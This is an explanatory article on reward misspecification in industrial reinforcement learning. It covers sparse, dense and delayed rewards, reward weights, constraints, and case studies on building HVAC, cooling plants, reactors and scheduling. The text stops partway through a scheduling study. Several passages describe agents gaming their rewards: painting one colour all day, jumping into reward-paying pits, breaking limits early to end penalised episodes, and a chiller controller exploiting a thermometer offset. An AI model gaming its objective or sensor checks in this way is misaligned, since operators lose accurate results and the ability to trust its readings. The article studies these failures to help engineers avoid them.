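# Reward misspecification in industrial reinforcement learning: sparse, dense and delayed rewards and unintended agent behaviour

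## Background: rewards, proxies and the two ways a reward can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Researchers have applied the method to job scheduling, warehouse retrieval, factory heating and turbine control. Engineers write a formula for the reward instead of programming the behaviour they want, and leave the program to find a way of operating that scores well. Reward misspecification occurs when the formula gives an unwanted way of running the plant a higher score than the way the engineers want.

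Most of the evidence comes from simulators. *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control* (Mayerhoff and Schmidt) reviewed 196 studies from 2018 to 2024 and found that most relied on synthetic simulations and only a small subset used real industrial data. None of the case studies had a learned controller running a live production system on its own for a sustained period.

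### A small production line

An imaginary production line has a saw that cuts wooden panels and a spray booth that paints them red or blue. A rack between the two holds up to ten panels. Switching colour requires twenty minutes of cleaning. A controller makes one decision a minute through an eight-hour shift.

The learning controller is the *agent*. The *state* is the situation it faces at a given minute: how full the rack is, which colour is in the booth, which orders are open and how much of the shift remains. Its *actions* are the things it can do, such as running the saw, pausing it or switching colour. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, here a shift of 480 steps. After every action, the line moves into a new state and the agent receives a reward, written $r_t$ for step $t$.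 These terms follow the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018).

What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future. Suppose the agent earns 100 points in the last minute of the shift. Seen from the first minute, those points are worth about 0.8 if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and about 62 if $\gamma$ is 0.999. This small change in $\gamma$ therefore greatly affects how much the end of the shift weighs against immediate rewards. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, set $\gamma$ to 0 in a teaching example, a five-by-five grid whose goal lies eight moves from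 the start, and the agent never learned to reach the goal.

### The true objective and the proxy reward

The people running the panel line want orders out on time in the right colour, little stock, and machines that last. This is the *true objective*, and probably nobody has written all of it down. The agent trains on a *proxy reward*, a formula standing in for it. Suppose the proxy gives one point per painted panel. An agent that maximises this will paint red all day, because each switch to blue loses twenty minutes of output, and the blue orders will go unfilled. This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in its title for much the same thing, and attributes the fault to the task description rather than the learning algorithm.

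Such gaps can arise in many ways because one production goal has infinitely many possible reward functions (Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues, 2025, *Optimizing Production Planning and Control*). Their examples of what designers reward are low inventories, short throughput times and reliable delivery. In practice the choice is narrower. Mayerhoff and Schmidt found that time-based measures dominate, chiefly makespan (the time needed to finish a set of jobs) and tardiness (how late orders are), while cost, sustainability and risk are mostly secondary terms.

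*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty proxies into three kinds, all of which can be applied to the panel line. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as output and machine wear with too little weight on wear. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as hours of machine running time for productivity. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, such as by counting the panels in the rack but not the pile in front of the saw.

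The experiments in that paper train an agent on the proxy and then grade it on the true reward, which is possible because the researchers wrote formulas for both. A factory seldom has a formula for the true reward. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) draws on experience at Siemens with problems such as gas and wind turbine control. In the real tasks behind the benchmark, the reward formula was always explicit, but the engineers sometimes had to adjust it before it expressed the goal properly.

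### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

A *sparse* reward is zero at nearly every step. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses one for job-shop scheduling, the problem of deciding in what order jobs visit a set of machines. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is minus the makespan (the total time needed to finish all the jobs). The agent therefore gets no feedback until it has completed a whole schedule, and then it receives a single number for all its decisions. Working out which decisions caused the result is called *credit assignment*.

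A *dense* reward gives informative feedback at every step or nearly every step. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a common set-up in which the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step until the process comes within a tolerance of its target. The survey rightly classes this reward as sparse, even though the penalty is non-zero, because an unchanging penalty doesn't help the agent tell a better action from a worse one.

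Making a reward dense need not change the goal. In *Topology-Aware and Highly Generalizable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Retrieval* (2025), the task is to fetch items from deep storage lanes with as little total tardiness as possible. The designers charge the agent at each decision for the tardiness added since the previous one, and these charges add up to the total. (Strictly, they add up only when $\gamma$ is 1. With discounting, lateness early in the episode costs more than the same lateness near the end.)

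A *delayed* reward arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the literature often confuses sparse with delayed rewards, although the difference is substantial. Some rewards, such as an end-of-shift bonus, are both, but either property can occur without the other.

A reward can be sparse without being delayed. Suppose the panel-line agent earns a point only for stopping the saw at the moment the blade cracks. It receives the point immediately, but blades hardly ever crack, so the reward is almost always the same whatever the agent does.

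For delay alone, the benchmark of Hein and colleagues is a good case. It pays at every step, and the formula is

$$r = -\text{consumption} - 3 \times \text{fatigue}$$

The operating cost in "consumption" is a weighted average of the costs from five to nine steps earlier, with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. An action has its largest effect on this part of the reward seven steps later, after the agent has had several chances to change the settings again. The designers added this lag because they had seen similar delayed and blurred effects in industrial equipment, such as in the heating process during combustion.

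*A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling* (2021) describes a milder version of this problem. Its dense reward penalises idle gaps on the machines, but when the agent assigns several jobs at the same moment, the whole penalty is applied to the last assignment. The designers judged this tolerable because the agent makes few assignments at any one moment.

### A wrong reward and an uninformative one

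A reward is *wrong* when the policy that maximises it is not the one people want. It is *uninformative* when that policy is the wanted one but the agent never finds it from the feedback it gets. The two failures can look identical on the shop floor, because in both cases the agent settles into unwanted behaviour.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) draws a version of this distinction. It separates designers who choose the wrong objective, and get harmful results even with perfect learning and unlimited data, from designers who choose the right objective but whose system learns badly. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes two corresponding qualities of a redesigned reward. The reward has "invariance" if its best policy is also best for the original task, and "informativeness" if it speeds up learning. A reward can have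 either quality without the other. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) adds that efficient learning and intended behaviour often conflict.

Jueng gives the clearest demonstration, on the same five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of +10 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner. Entering either of two pits ends the episode and normally gives −10, and any other move gives −0.1. Jueng raised the pit reward to +5 and trained ten agents from different random starting points, and all ten ended up in a pit. The result was the same at +20.

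The grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the eight-move route to the goal is worth

$$-0.1\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^6) + 10\,\gamma^7 \approx 6.38$$

and the four-move route to a pit that pays $R$ is worth

$$-0.1\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2) + R\,\gamma^3.$$

At $R = 5$ the pit route is worth about 4.0, so the best policy under the edited reward is still to walk to the goal. None of the ten agents learned this policy, because the pit is closer and ends the episode, so they rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. The two routes are worth the same at $R = 7.774$. At $R = 20$ the pit route is worth 16.86, so the agents that jumped in were maximising the reward as written. Jueng reports that the +5 case also looked like reward hacking at first.

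The two failures need different repairs. A wrong reward has to be changed, because more training or a better algorithm only makes the agent more reliable at the wrong thing. If the reward is uninformative, the goal can stay the same, but the agent needs help learning, such as wider exploration, an easier starting point, or intermediate hints that don't change the best policy. On Jueng's grid, removing the pit's reward would fix both cases, because the pit is obviously the lure. In a plant the lure is usually harder to spot, and an engineer who misdiagnoses the failure may spend weeks rewriting a formula whose best policy was fine.

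*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* warns that reward hints based on distance to the target can create artificial local optima, which are second-best behaviours that the agent settles into because every small change lowers its score. Such hints can also bias what the agent finally learns.

An agent can also fail to find the best policy for two reasons. It may never have succeeded, which is a failure of exploration, or it may have succeeded but been unable to connect its successes with the actions responsible, which is a failure of credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes checking whether the recorded experience contains enough successful runs, in which case exploration was adequate. How many runs are enough remains an open question.

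Jueng's check needs the exact best policy, which nobody can compute for a real factory. Where an older controller already runs the plant, engineers can do a rougher check by scoring that controller with the agent's reward formula. If the old controller scores higher, the agent has missed behaviour that earns more reward. If the agent scores higher but the operators still dislike what it does, the formula may be wrong.

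### What sets industrial tasks apart

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. They include delays in sensors, actuators or rewards; limits that the system should never or rarely break; states that the agent can only partly observe; and rewards that have several objectives or are poorly specified. Industrial plants tend to have many of these problems at once.

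Work passes through several stages, and a decision at one stage affects the decisions at the next. Mayerhoff and Schmidt give the example of order release, which directly affects the queues that dispatching must later handle. Different streams of work also compete for the same equipment. In the waste-sorting plant that *ContainerGym* (2023) is based on, many containers share a few processing units, and an overflow can stop the whole facility.

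The actions that matter may also be rare. On the panel line, a well-timed colour switch matters more than hundreds of minutes of continuing as before, and an agent that explores at random will rarely make one. Training on the real equipment is costly and risky, so engineers usually train the agent in a simulator. A simulator fitted to data from the real plant is called a *digital twin*.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with nearly all of these features, the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store supply hot water. The operators care about five things that partly conflict: running cost, security of supply, energy efficiency, wear and carbon dioxide emissions. Only some of these have a price in euros, so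 the designers had to choose weights for the rest.

The network also responds slowly, and storing heat now may save money only hours later, when electricity prices change. The agent decides every three minutes, so a daily price cycle lasts 480 steps, the same number as the shift on the panel line. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a saving one day ahead would count for less than a hundredth of its value. The designers included $\gamma$ among the settings to tune instead of fixing it by hand.

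The agent trained in a digital twin that matched measured electricity use to within 6% and gas use to within 5% over two days. In 90 simulated days, it earned more total reward than the existing rule-based controller and cut running costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three days on the real network, however, it cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with 8.3 for the old controller. The water also fell short of its target temperature by 3.5 kelvin, compared with 1.1 kelvin under the old controller.

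The agent behaved oddly in both settings. One of the two heat and power units never ran, and the heat store switched constantly between charging and discharging without exploiting price swings. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to three coupled causes, whose effects they do not separate: the agent had no forecasts, the weights and delayed returns may have given too little support to long-term savings, and the discount factor undervalued the future.

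By the rough check above, the simulated result rules out the simplest explanation, that the agent learned nothing useful. The agent may still have missed a better policy under the same reward. Total reward can also rise while individual figures get worse. In simulation, the measure of wear, which is higher when running is long and uninterrupted, fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4. The agent's policy increased wear in exchange for other gains, but stayed above the manufacturer's minimum of 3 hours. Whether that counts as a wrong reward depends on what the operators would have chosen.

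The gap between the simulator and the real network is a different kind of problem, because the policy and reward formula were the same in both and the plant differed from its model. An engineer whose trained agent does badly on real equipment has to consider a mismatch between the plant and its model before rewriting the reward.

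## Choosing what to reward, what to penalise and what to forbid

Before engineers write a reward formula, they have to sort the plant's goals. Some goals can be traded against each other, as when a lower electricity bill may be worth a slightly warm office. Others are limits, such as the highest safe pressure in a vessel, and no saving justifies breaking them. Goals that can be traded usually become weighted terms in the reward. A limit can become a *constraint*, a rule that the policy must respect, separate from the reward.

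Drijver (2023), in *Robotic Packaging Optimization with Reinforcement Learning and Real-World Data*, divided the goals of a food-packaging machine into an objective and constraints. Four robots lift packaged products from one conveyor belt into boxes on another, and the agent sets the speed of the box belt. The objective is to lose as few products as possible. Under the constraints, the machine must place at least 99.8% of the products, let no box leave empty or part-filled, and keep the belt's acceleration below a maximum. Without the rule about boxes, an agent might lose fewer products by running many boxes past the robots and letting some leave half full. In a simulator that replayed recorded product flows, the trained agent exceeded the 99.8% requirement and sent out only full boxes.

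### Weights as exchange rates

The usual trade in building control is between energy and comfort. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, use a reward of this form for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC):

$$r_t = -\,\omega\,\lambda_P\,P_t \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_C\,d_t$$

$P_t$ is the power that the equipment draws, and $d_t$ is how many degrees the room is outside its comfort range (zero when inside it). The weight $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of energy and comfort. The constants $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_C$ bring kilowatts and degrees to a similar scale.

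Suppose $\omega$ is 0.5, $\lambda_P$ is 0.1 per kilowatt and $\lambda_C$ is 1 per degree. A cooling unit draws 30 kW, and without it the room would be 2 degrees too warm. Switching the unit off saves 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 points per step and costs 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1.0. The agent therefore switches it off and leaves the room too warm. The saving and the cost are equal at

$$d = \frac{\omega\,\lambda_P\,P}{(1-\omega)\,\lambda_C} = 3 \text{ degrees.}$$

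With equal weights, the agent therefore tolerates a room up to 3 degrees out of range, although nobody chose that figure. This break-even point falls to 1 degree if comfort gets 75% of the weight and rises to 9 degrees if it gets 25%. In practice, a room's temperature drifts over many steps, and the agent compares totals over those steps.

One way to check a weight is to convert it into money. In this example, one degree counts as much as 10 kW, which over a 15-minute step is 2.5 kilowatt-hours, or 50 cents if electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A building manager can probably judge whether avoiding a quarter of an hour at one degree out of range is worth 50 cents, but will have no view on whether $\omega$ should be 0.5. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) give a version of the formula that multiplies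 power by the current electricity tariff, so that comfort is the only term without a market price. They also warn that such weightings transfer poorly. The example suggests why, since a 60 kW unit would move the break-even point from 3 degrees to 6.

Manjavacas and colleagues tested the formula on two simulated buildings, a five-zone office and a two-zone data centre, in hot, mixed and cool climates. Each episode covered a year in 15-minute steps. At equal weights, no learned controller beat a simple set of seasonal rules in the office. In the data centre, an agent trained with TD3, an algorithm suited to continuous settings such as temperatures, earned more reward than the rule-based controller in all three climates. It saved power by keeping the rooms close to their upper temperature limit, but this meant it exceeded the limit more often. In the hot climate, the excess was always less than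 0.7 degrees. That might be acceptable in an office but not for equipment with a strict maximum.

Manjavacas and colleagues then retrained the best agent for each building with comfort given 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the weight. As that share rose, comfort violations generally fell, with the largest improvement between 25% and 50%, and power use usually went up. In the office in the cool climate, however, comfort improved with hardly any extra power use. In two of the six combinations of building and climate, an agent trained on comfort alone did slightly worse on comfort than one at 75%. Further runs at 95%, 97% and 99% gave nearly the same results, and the researchers concluded that the agents had reached a physical limit; changing the weight can't improve comfort beyond what the equipment can deliver.

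These results support training agents at several weights in simulation and letting the operators choose among the outcomes. The extra power needed for comfort differed so much between the buildings that nobody could have predicted it from the formula. Weights are also easy to get backwards. In the paper's reward formula $\omega$ multiplies power, but in its description of these experiments $\omega = 1$ means the agent was trained on comfort alone.

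Even fixed reward weights don't determine the outcome. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained two agents on the same reward formula for eight simulated zones at a site in Morocco. One used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy changes at each update. The other used soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages varied actions during training.

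| Controller | Energy per year (kWh) | Time steps with any zone outside 20–26 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 8,330 | 46.6% |
| PPO agent | 8,126 | 15.4% |
| SAC agent | 6,034 | 37.8% |

Both agents had the same reward function, so unless their policies earned equal reward, at least one agent did not find the best policy. An engineer who saw only the SAC result might raise the comfort weight, although switching algorithms and keeping the old weights would also have improved comfort.

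The formula also adds up discomfort across all eight zones, so gains elsewhere can offset severe discomfort in one room. Under the SAC agent, the most crowded zone accumulated 10,713 degree-hours outside the range over the year, compared with a median of 4,513. A separate limit for each room would prevent this trade-off.

### Goals that the reward leaves out

A goal missing from the reward has, in effect, a weight of zero. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator of a large cooling plant. Its chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool the water, use most of the power. The basic reward depends only on the plant's power use $W$:

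$$r = \frac{1}{W/\alpha + 1}$$

With the constant $\alpha$ at 1,000 kW, the reward is 1 when the plant draws no power, 0.5 at 1,000 kW and 0.25 at 3,000 kW. In the easiest task, the agent decides how many chillers to run and temperature does not matter, so the best policy is to run none. Agents trained with three algorithms all learned this easily. The designers deliberately left temperature out of this task, the first in a series of increasing difficulty, but an engineer who forgot to include it would get the same policy.

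The later tasks keep the reward and add limits. When the agent may run only one or two chillers, the best policy is to run one. When the water must also stay within a temperature range while the weather varies, the best policy is to run one or two depending on conditions. That policy is close to what a real operator would want, but the limits also made the task harder to learn, and only one of the three algorithms learned the policy.

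In this simulator, breaking a hard limit ends the episode, which deters the agent because every step gives a positive reward. An episode has ten steps, so a plant that draws 1,000 kW and stays within its limits earns about 5 points (ignoring discounting), while one that breaks a limit at the first step earns at most 1. If the reward were $-W/1000$ instead, the plant that stayed within its limits would score −10, while one that broke a limit immediately would score around zero. The agent would then learn to break a limit as soon as possible. Engineers who end episodes on violations therefore need to check the sign of the reward, or add a final penalty larger than the total penalty the agent avoids by stopping early.

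### Secondary goals as penalties

Factories also have many rules that concern neither the main goal nor energy costs. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) studied such rules in a simulated factory with a five-by-five grid of machines. Up to eight agents each carry an item between machines, along paths that often fit only one agent at a time. The basic reward is +1 for each completed processing task and −0.1 for each step. The researchers then added penalties one at a time and trained four agents with each version.

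| Penalised behaviour | Penalty in the combined reward | Effect of adding the penalty alone |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing at the wrong machine | 0.2 | Violations fell with a small penalty, but work took longer, and more so as the penalty grew |
| Trying to leave the marked paths | 0.1 | Violations fell with a small penalty, with no effect on speed |
| Colliding with another agent | 0.4 | Violations fell only with a larger penalty, and big penalties slowed learning |

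None of these behaviours helps an agent. Using the wrong machine leaves the item unchanged, and an agent that attempts an impossible move stays where it is. Agents trained with the basic reward still made these mistakes in the training time available, and the penalties made the mistakes less frequent. Combining all three penalties did not change the speed of four agents but slowed eight agents down.

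Agents must freeze while an emergency signal is active, but an agent that ignores the signal finishes its work sooner. Ritz and colleagues deducted 1 point for each violation, as much as an agent earns for completing a task. Six agents trained with every penalty from the start learned to obey the signal, but failed to finish their work within the 50 steps allowed. When the researchers began with a simpler reward and added the remaining penalties halfway through training, the agents finished in good time and kept violations low.

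Ritz and colleagues suggest that some penalties discourage exploration when they apply from the beginning. An agent penalised for every wrong machine may avoid machines before it has learned which ones are useful. Adding penalties later does not always help. With eight agents, it let one learning algorithm cut violations while working almost as fast as under the basic reward, but it disrupted the learning of another.

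The researchers also propose that a requirement may not belong in the factory's specification if it needs no term in the reward. That seems too strong, because agents may follow a rule without losing reward in one simulated layout, then start breaking it when demand rises or a machine moves.

### Four ways to enforce a limit

A penalty is easy to add, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within a limit. In the cooling example, the agent breaks the comfort range whenever the energy saving exceeds the penalty. To prevent the 2-degree violation, the penalty would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 0.75 points per degree, and a larger cooling unit would need an even larger penalty. An engineer can try to cover every case with an enormous penalty, but the agent might then obey the rule and fail at its task, as the agents in the emergency test did.

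*Constrained optimisation* lets the engineer state the limit and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected amount of violation and $d$ is the amount allowed, the problem is to maximise $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$. A common approach combines these into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\mu) = J_r(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

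The multiplier $\mu$ is the price of a unit of violation. During training, the algorithm improves the policy at the current price and then adjusts the price, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Suppose the building manager allows an average violation of 0.1 degrees per step. An agent that leaves the room 2 degrees too warm exceeds this limit, so the penalty per degree rises. Once the penalty passes 0.75 points per degree, running the 30 kW unit becomes the better choice. The manager only has to set the limit in degrees and doesn't have to work out the penalty in points.

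The guarantee is weak, however. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, note that constrained policy optimisation, a prominent method of this type, respects limits in expectation. A policy can meet a limit on average and still break it badly at times. If a room may be out of range for 1% of the year, the agent can use up the whole allowance in three and a half consecutive days of a heatwave. The agent also breaks the limit during training, while the penalty for violations is still too low. The penalty can overshoot and then oscillate, because violations become attractive again once it falls. If no policy can meet the limit, as when a cooling system is already at its physical maximum, the penalty keeps rising until the energy term has little effect on what the agent learns.

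*Action masking* removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices at each step. On the panel line from the previous section, engineers could remove "run the saw" whenever the rack is full. The agent would then never overfill the rack, even on its first day of training, as long as the panel count is correct. Masking works for limits that a single action can break. It can't ensure that the blue orders are ready by the end of the shift, because no single action makes them late.

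Masking also doesn't teach an agent what to do instead. Ritz and colleagues give the example of several agents that need to leave through the same exit. Masking every move that would cause a collision keeps them apart, but they may all stand still forever. The reward still has to make it worthwhile for one of them to give way.

When a limit concerns an action's later consequences, engineers can add a *filter*. A model predicts the consequences of each available action, and the controller discards any action predicted to break a limit. The protection depends on the quality of the predictions. A filter that predicts only 15 minutes ahead will miss a violation that takes two hours to develop, and an overcautious filter may reject every available action. The cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, ran into both problems.

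### The cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live trials at two chiller plants. One served several university buildings, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Trane's hand-written rules normally controlled both plants. The learned controller, BCOOLER, adjusted 12 kinds of setting, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps, and sent new values every five minutes.

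The reward was the negative of the energy that the plant used in each five-minute step. On its own, this would favour shutting the plant down, as in the simulated example. The operators' other requirements became 83 constraints. Of these, 59 applied to the settings themselves, such as a maximum target temperature for a chiller, and the controller had to respect them without exception. The other 24 applied to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the supply water. At each step, BCOOLER worked as follows:

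1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the 59 limits on actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value of each of the 24 limited readings.
3. It discarded any combination that it expected to break a limit, and left a wider margin where the ten networks disagreed.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy prediction, again marking down those on which the networks disagreed. In 5% of cases it tried a promising but uncertain one, to gather new data.

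Small violations of the 24 reading limits were acceptable, which would normally make them good candidates for penalties, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to elicit specific penalty values. A facility manager can easily tell when something is wrong, but has never had to list every possible violation in advance or decide how heavily to penalise each one. It was also impossible to guarantee that readings would stay within the limits, because they depend partly on the weather and other things the controller can't affect. As a compromise, the filter keeps readings within the limits whenever its predictions are right.

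The team alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept within the limits on sensor readings about as often as the existing rules did. The team had tuned those rules before the trials, so the saving over an ordinary plant might be larger. But the trials covered only the months between cool and warm seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity.

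Some of the saving came from a tradeoff that the old rules handled crudely. BCOOLER often ran the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which let the chillers use less power and lowered total power use.

The team still had to specify the limits after moving them out of the reward. In some steps the constraints contradicted each other and left no permissible action, so control went back to the existing rules. The old controller also sometimes took sensible actions that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited, and the team had to work through these cases with Trane and relax the limits one by one. Comparison with the existing controller makes overly tight constraints easy to notice, but a missing constraint may show up only when something goes wrong.

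The 15-minute forecast was also too short for deciding when to stop a chiller. Chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the decision required a two-hour view of demand. The team used hand-written rules for this decision instead of the learned model. They also left out the order in which the chillers took turns, which has effects over several weeks. The reported savings therefore came from both learning and conventional rules.

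The learning nearly failed because the data varied too little. The team had no accurate simulator, and the old controller had chosen much the same settings throughout the historical records. Networks trained on these records predicted energy use well, but the settings had almost no effect on their predictions, so the networks were useless for choosing between settings. The team built tests that changed one setting at a time and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They also cut the number of input measurements from 176 to 50 and trained only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. The trials were too short to show how much each fix contributed.

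Sensors also drifted, and in some cases a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where a 45 °F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the shared reading to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful discovery, but if the shared thermometer had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have let the water exceed the limit without the reading showing it.

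### Limits outside the reward in more recent work

Sometimes a simple override is enough to enforce a limit. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a controller for an air-handling unit whose reward depends only on how far the room is from 22 °C. A fixed rule replaces any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. The reward therefore needs no term for air quality, and the ventilation requirement is met whatever the agent has learned, as long as the sensor and the fans work.

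Chemical plants have more limits that interact. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) addresses this by giving the agent less to control in a simulated industrial reactor that makes polymer in batches. Plants often run such reactors from a recipe, a sequence of steps written by experts, while simple feedback controllers hold each temperature at its target. The agent keeps the recipe's structure and chooses only its 14 numbers, such as how quickly to increase the feed and what temperature to aim for.

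In 50 test batches, the recipe-based agents broke no limits and finished on average more than an hour sooner than a hand-tuned recipe. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 agents that controlled the feed and cooling water directly. Only 58 of them completed all 50 batches, and the one with the fewest violations still broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it visited.

Both groups had large penalties for violations in their rewards, so the penalties alone can't explain the difference. The recipe made it far harder to do something dangerous. It also seems to have made the choice of reward less critical. Brandner and Lucia tried rewarding the amount of product, the speed of the batch and a combination of the two, and all three led to similar policies. But an agent confined to a recipe can't discover ways of running the reactor that the recipe doesn't allow. The 50 simulated batches without a violation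 are encouraging, but they don't prove that a violation is impossible.

Durkin and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Shell, apply the protection after the agent has proposed an action. Their agents learned to control a simulated continuous polymer reactor using only recorded operation under conventional controllers, and tended to settle slightly away from the target. The researchers then trained a separate network to score each action in the current state, with lower scores for actions it estimates to be better, and designed it so that the scores always have a single minimum. When the agent proposes an action, a correction layer adjusts it towards one with a lower score, without retraining the agent.

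With this correction, the reactor remained stable during start-up and changes of product grade, and the method could outperform conventional control. Engineers don't have to write out the limits, which helps when the limits are hard to specify. But the method therefore doesn't check actions against explicit limits, and the correction can be wrong wherever the estimated cost is wrong. Durkin and colleagues did not train the network to provide a formal proof of stability.

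Ziadi and colleagues tried to prove that their trained PPO agent would keep every room in a building between 20 and 26 °C if all the rooms started in that range. They estimated how sharply room temperatures can respond to changes in the weather, the settings and the state of the building, then used those estimates to check whether any room could leave the range. The policy passed with a margin of 2.003 degrees. Yet in the year-long simulation, at least one room was outside the range in 15.4% of the time steps. This is hard to reconcile with the proof, which implies that the rooms never leave the range once they are all inside it. The estimates came from recorded simulation data instead of the building's physical equations, so the proof holds only if those data captured the sharpest responses that can occur.

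## Deciding between sparse and dense rewards

After choosing what to reward, engineers have to decide how often to give the reward. A sparse reward can match the true objective exactly. If a robot's task is to plug in a cable, the reward can be 1 when the cable carries a signal and 0 otherwise. But the agent learns nothing useful until it succeeds by accident.

Suppose an untrained robot picks up the plug in one attempt out of 100. From there it reaches the socket one time in 100, and from the socket it completes the insertion one time in 100. Its chance $p$ of success in an episode is then one in a million, and its chance of succeeding at least once in $n$ episodes is

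$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a robot succeeds at inserting a plug about once in a million attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1% after 10,000 episodes and 63% after a million. At one attempt a minute, a real robot would need almost two years to run a million episodes. A simulator running 64,000 copies of the task would need only about 16 episodes per copy. Starting every episode with the plug already at the socket helps even more, because the robot then succeeds about once in 100 attempts.

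Some end-of-episode rewards are easier to find. A finished production schedule always has a length, so an agent rewarded for short schedules gets a meaningful score even for a bad one. The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each scheduling decision contributed to the final length.

A dense reward, such as one based on the distance between plug and socket, gives useful feedback from the first attempt. But it rewards closeness as well as insertion. An agent may learn to push the plug against the rim of the socket because backing off to realign it would lower the reward.

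This conflict need not arise when the objective adds up over time, like tardiness in the earlier warehouse example. The waiting time of a set of orders also adds up, but a successful insertion does not. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between scheduling studies, which tend to favour dense rewards, and assembly studies, where sparse rewards often do well.

### The Munich scheduling study

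Wegmann and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested 117 reward functions on a single task. The task is to schedule orders for a maker of special machinery, which installs and tests its machines on a shop floor with six modules of four fields each. Each machine needs one, two or four fields. The agent takes the orders one by one and gives each a place and a start date. It may not start an order before the machine arrives, use an occupied field or schedule work past the end of the planning period. If it tries, nothing happens and it has to choose again.

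The company wanted short waits between a machine's arrival and the start of work, and as many on-time deliveries as possible. Each training episode had 30 orders drawn from a database of 10,971. The researchers trained the agents with PPO and tested them on five fixed sets of 30 consecutive orders, with ten schedules per set.

To organise the search, they drew eight design principles from the literature:

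| Design principle | Options |
|---|---|
| Performance measure | For an order, a resource or the whole plant, or a combination |
| Timing | Dense, sparse or both |
| Type of function | Continuous or in steps |
| Shape of the curve | Polynomial or exponential |
| Range of values | Positive, negative or both |
| Normalisation | Yes or no |
| Forbidden actions | Penalty, restricted set of actions or action masking |
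| Missed targets | Penalised or not |

These options allow 1,728 combinations before anyone chooses a specific formula. Wegmann and colleagues therefore changed one principle at a time and carried the best result forward.

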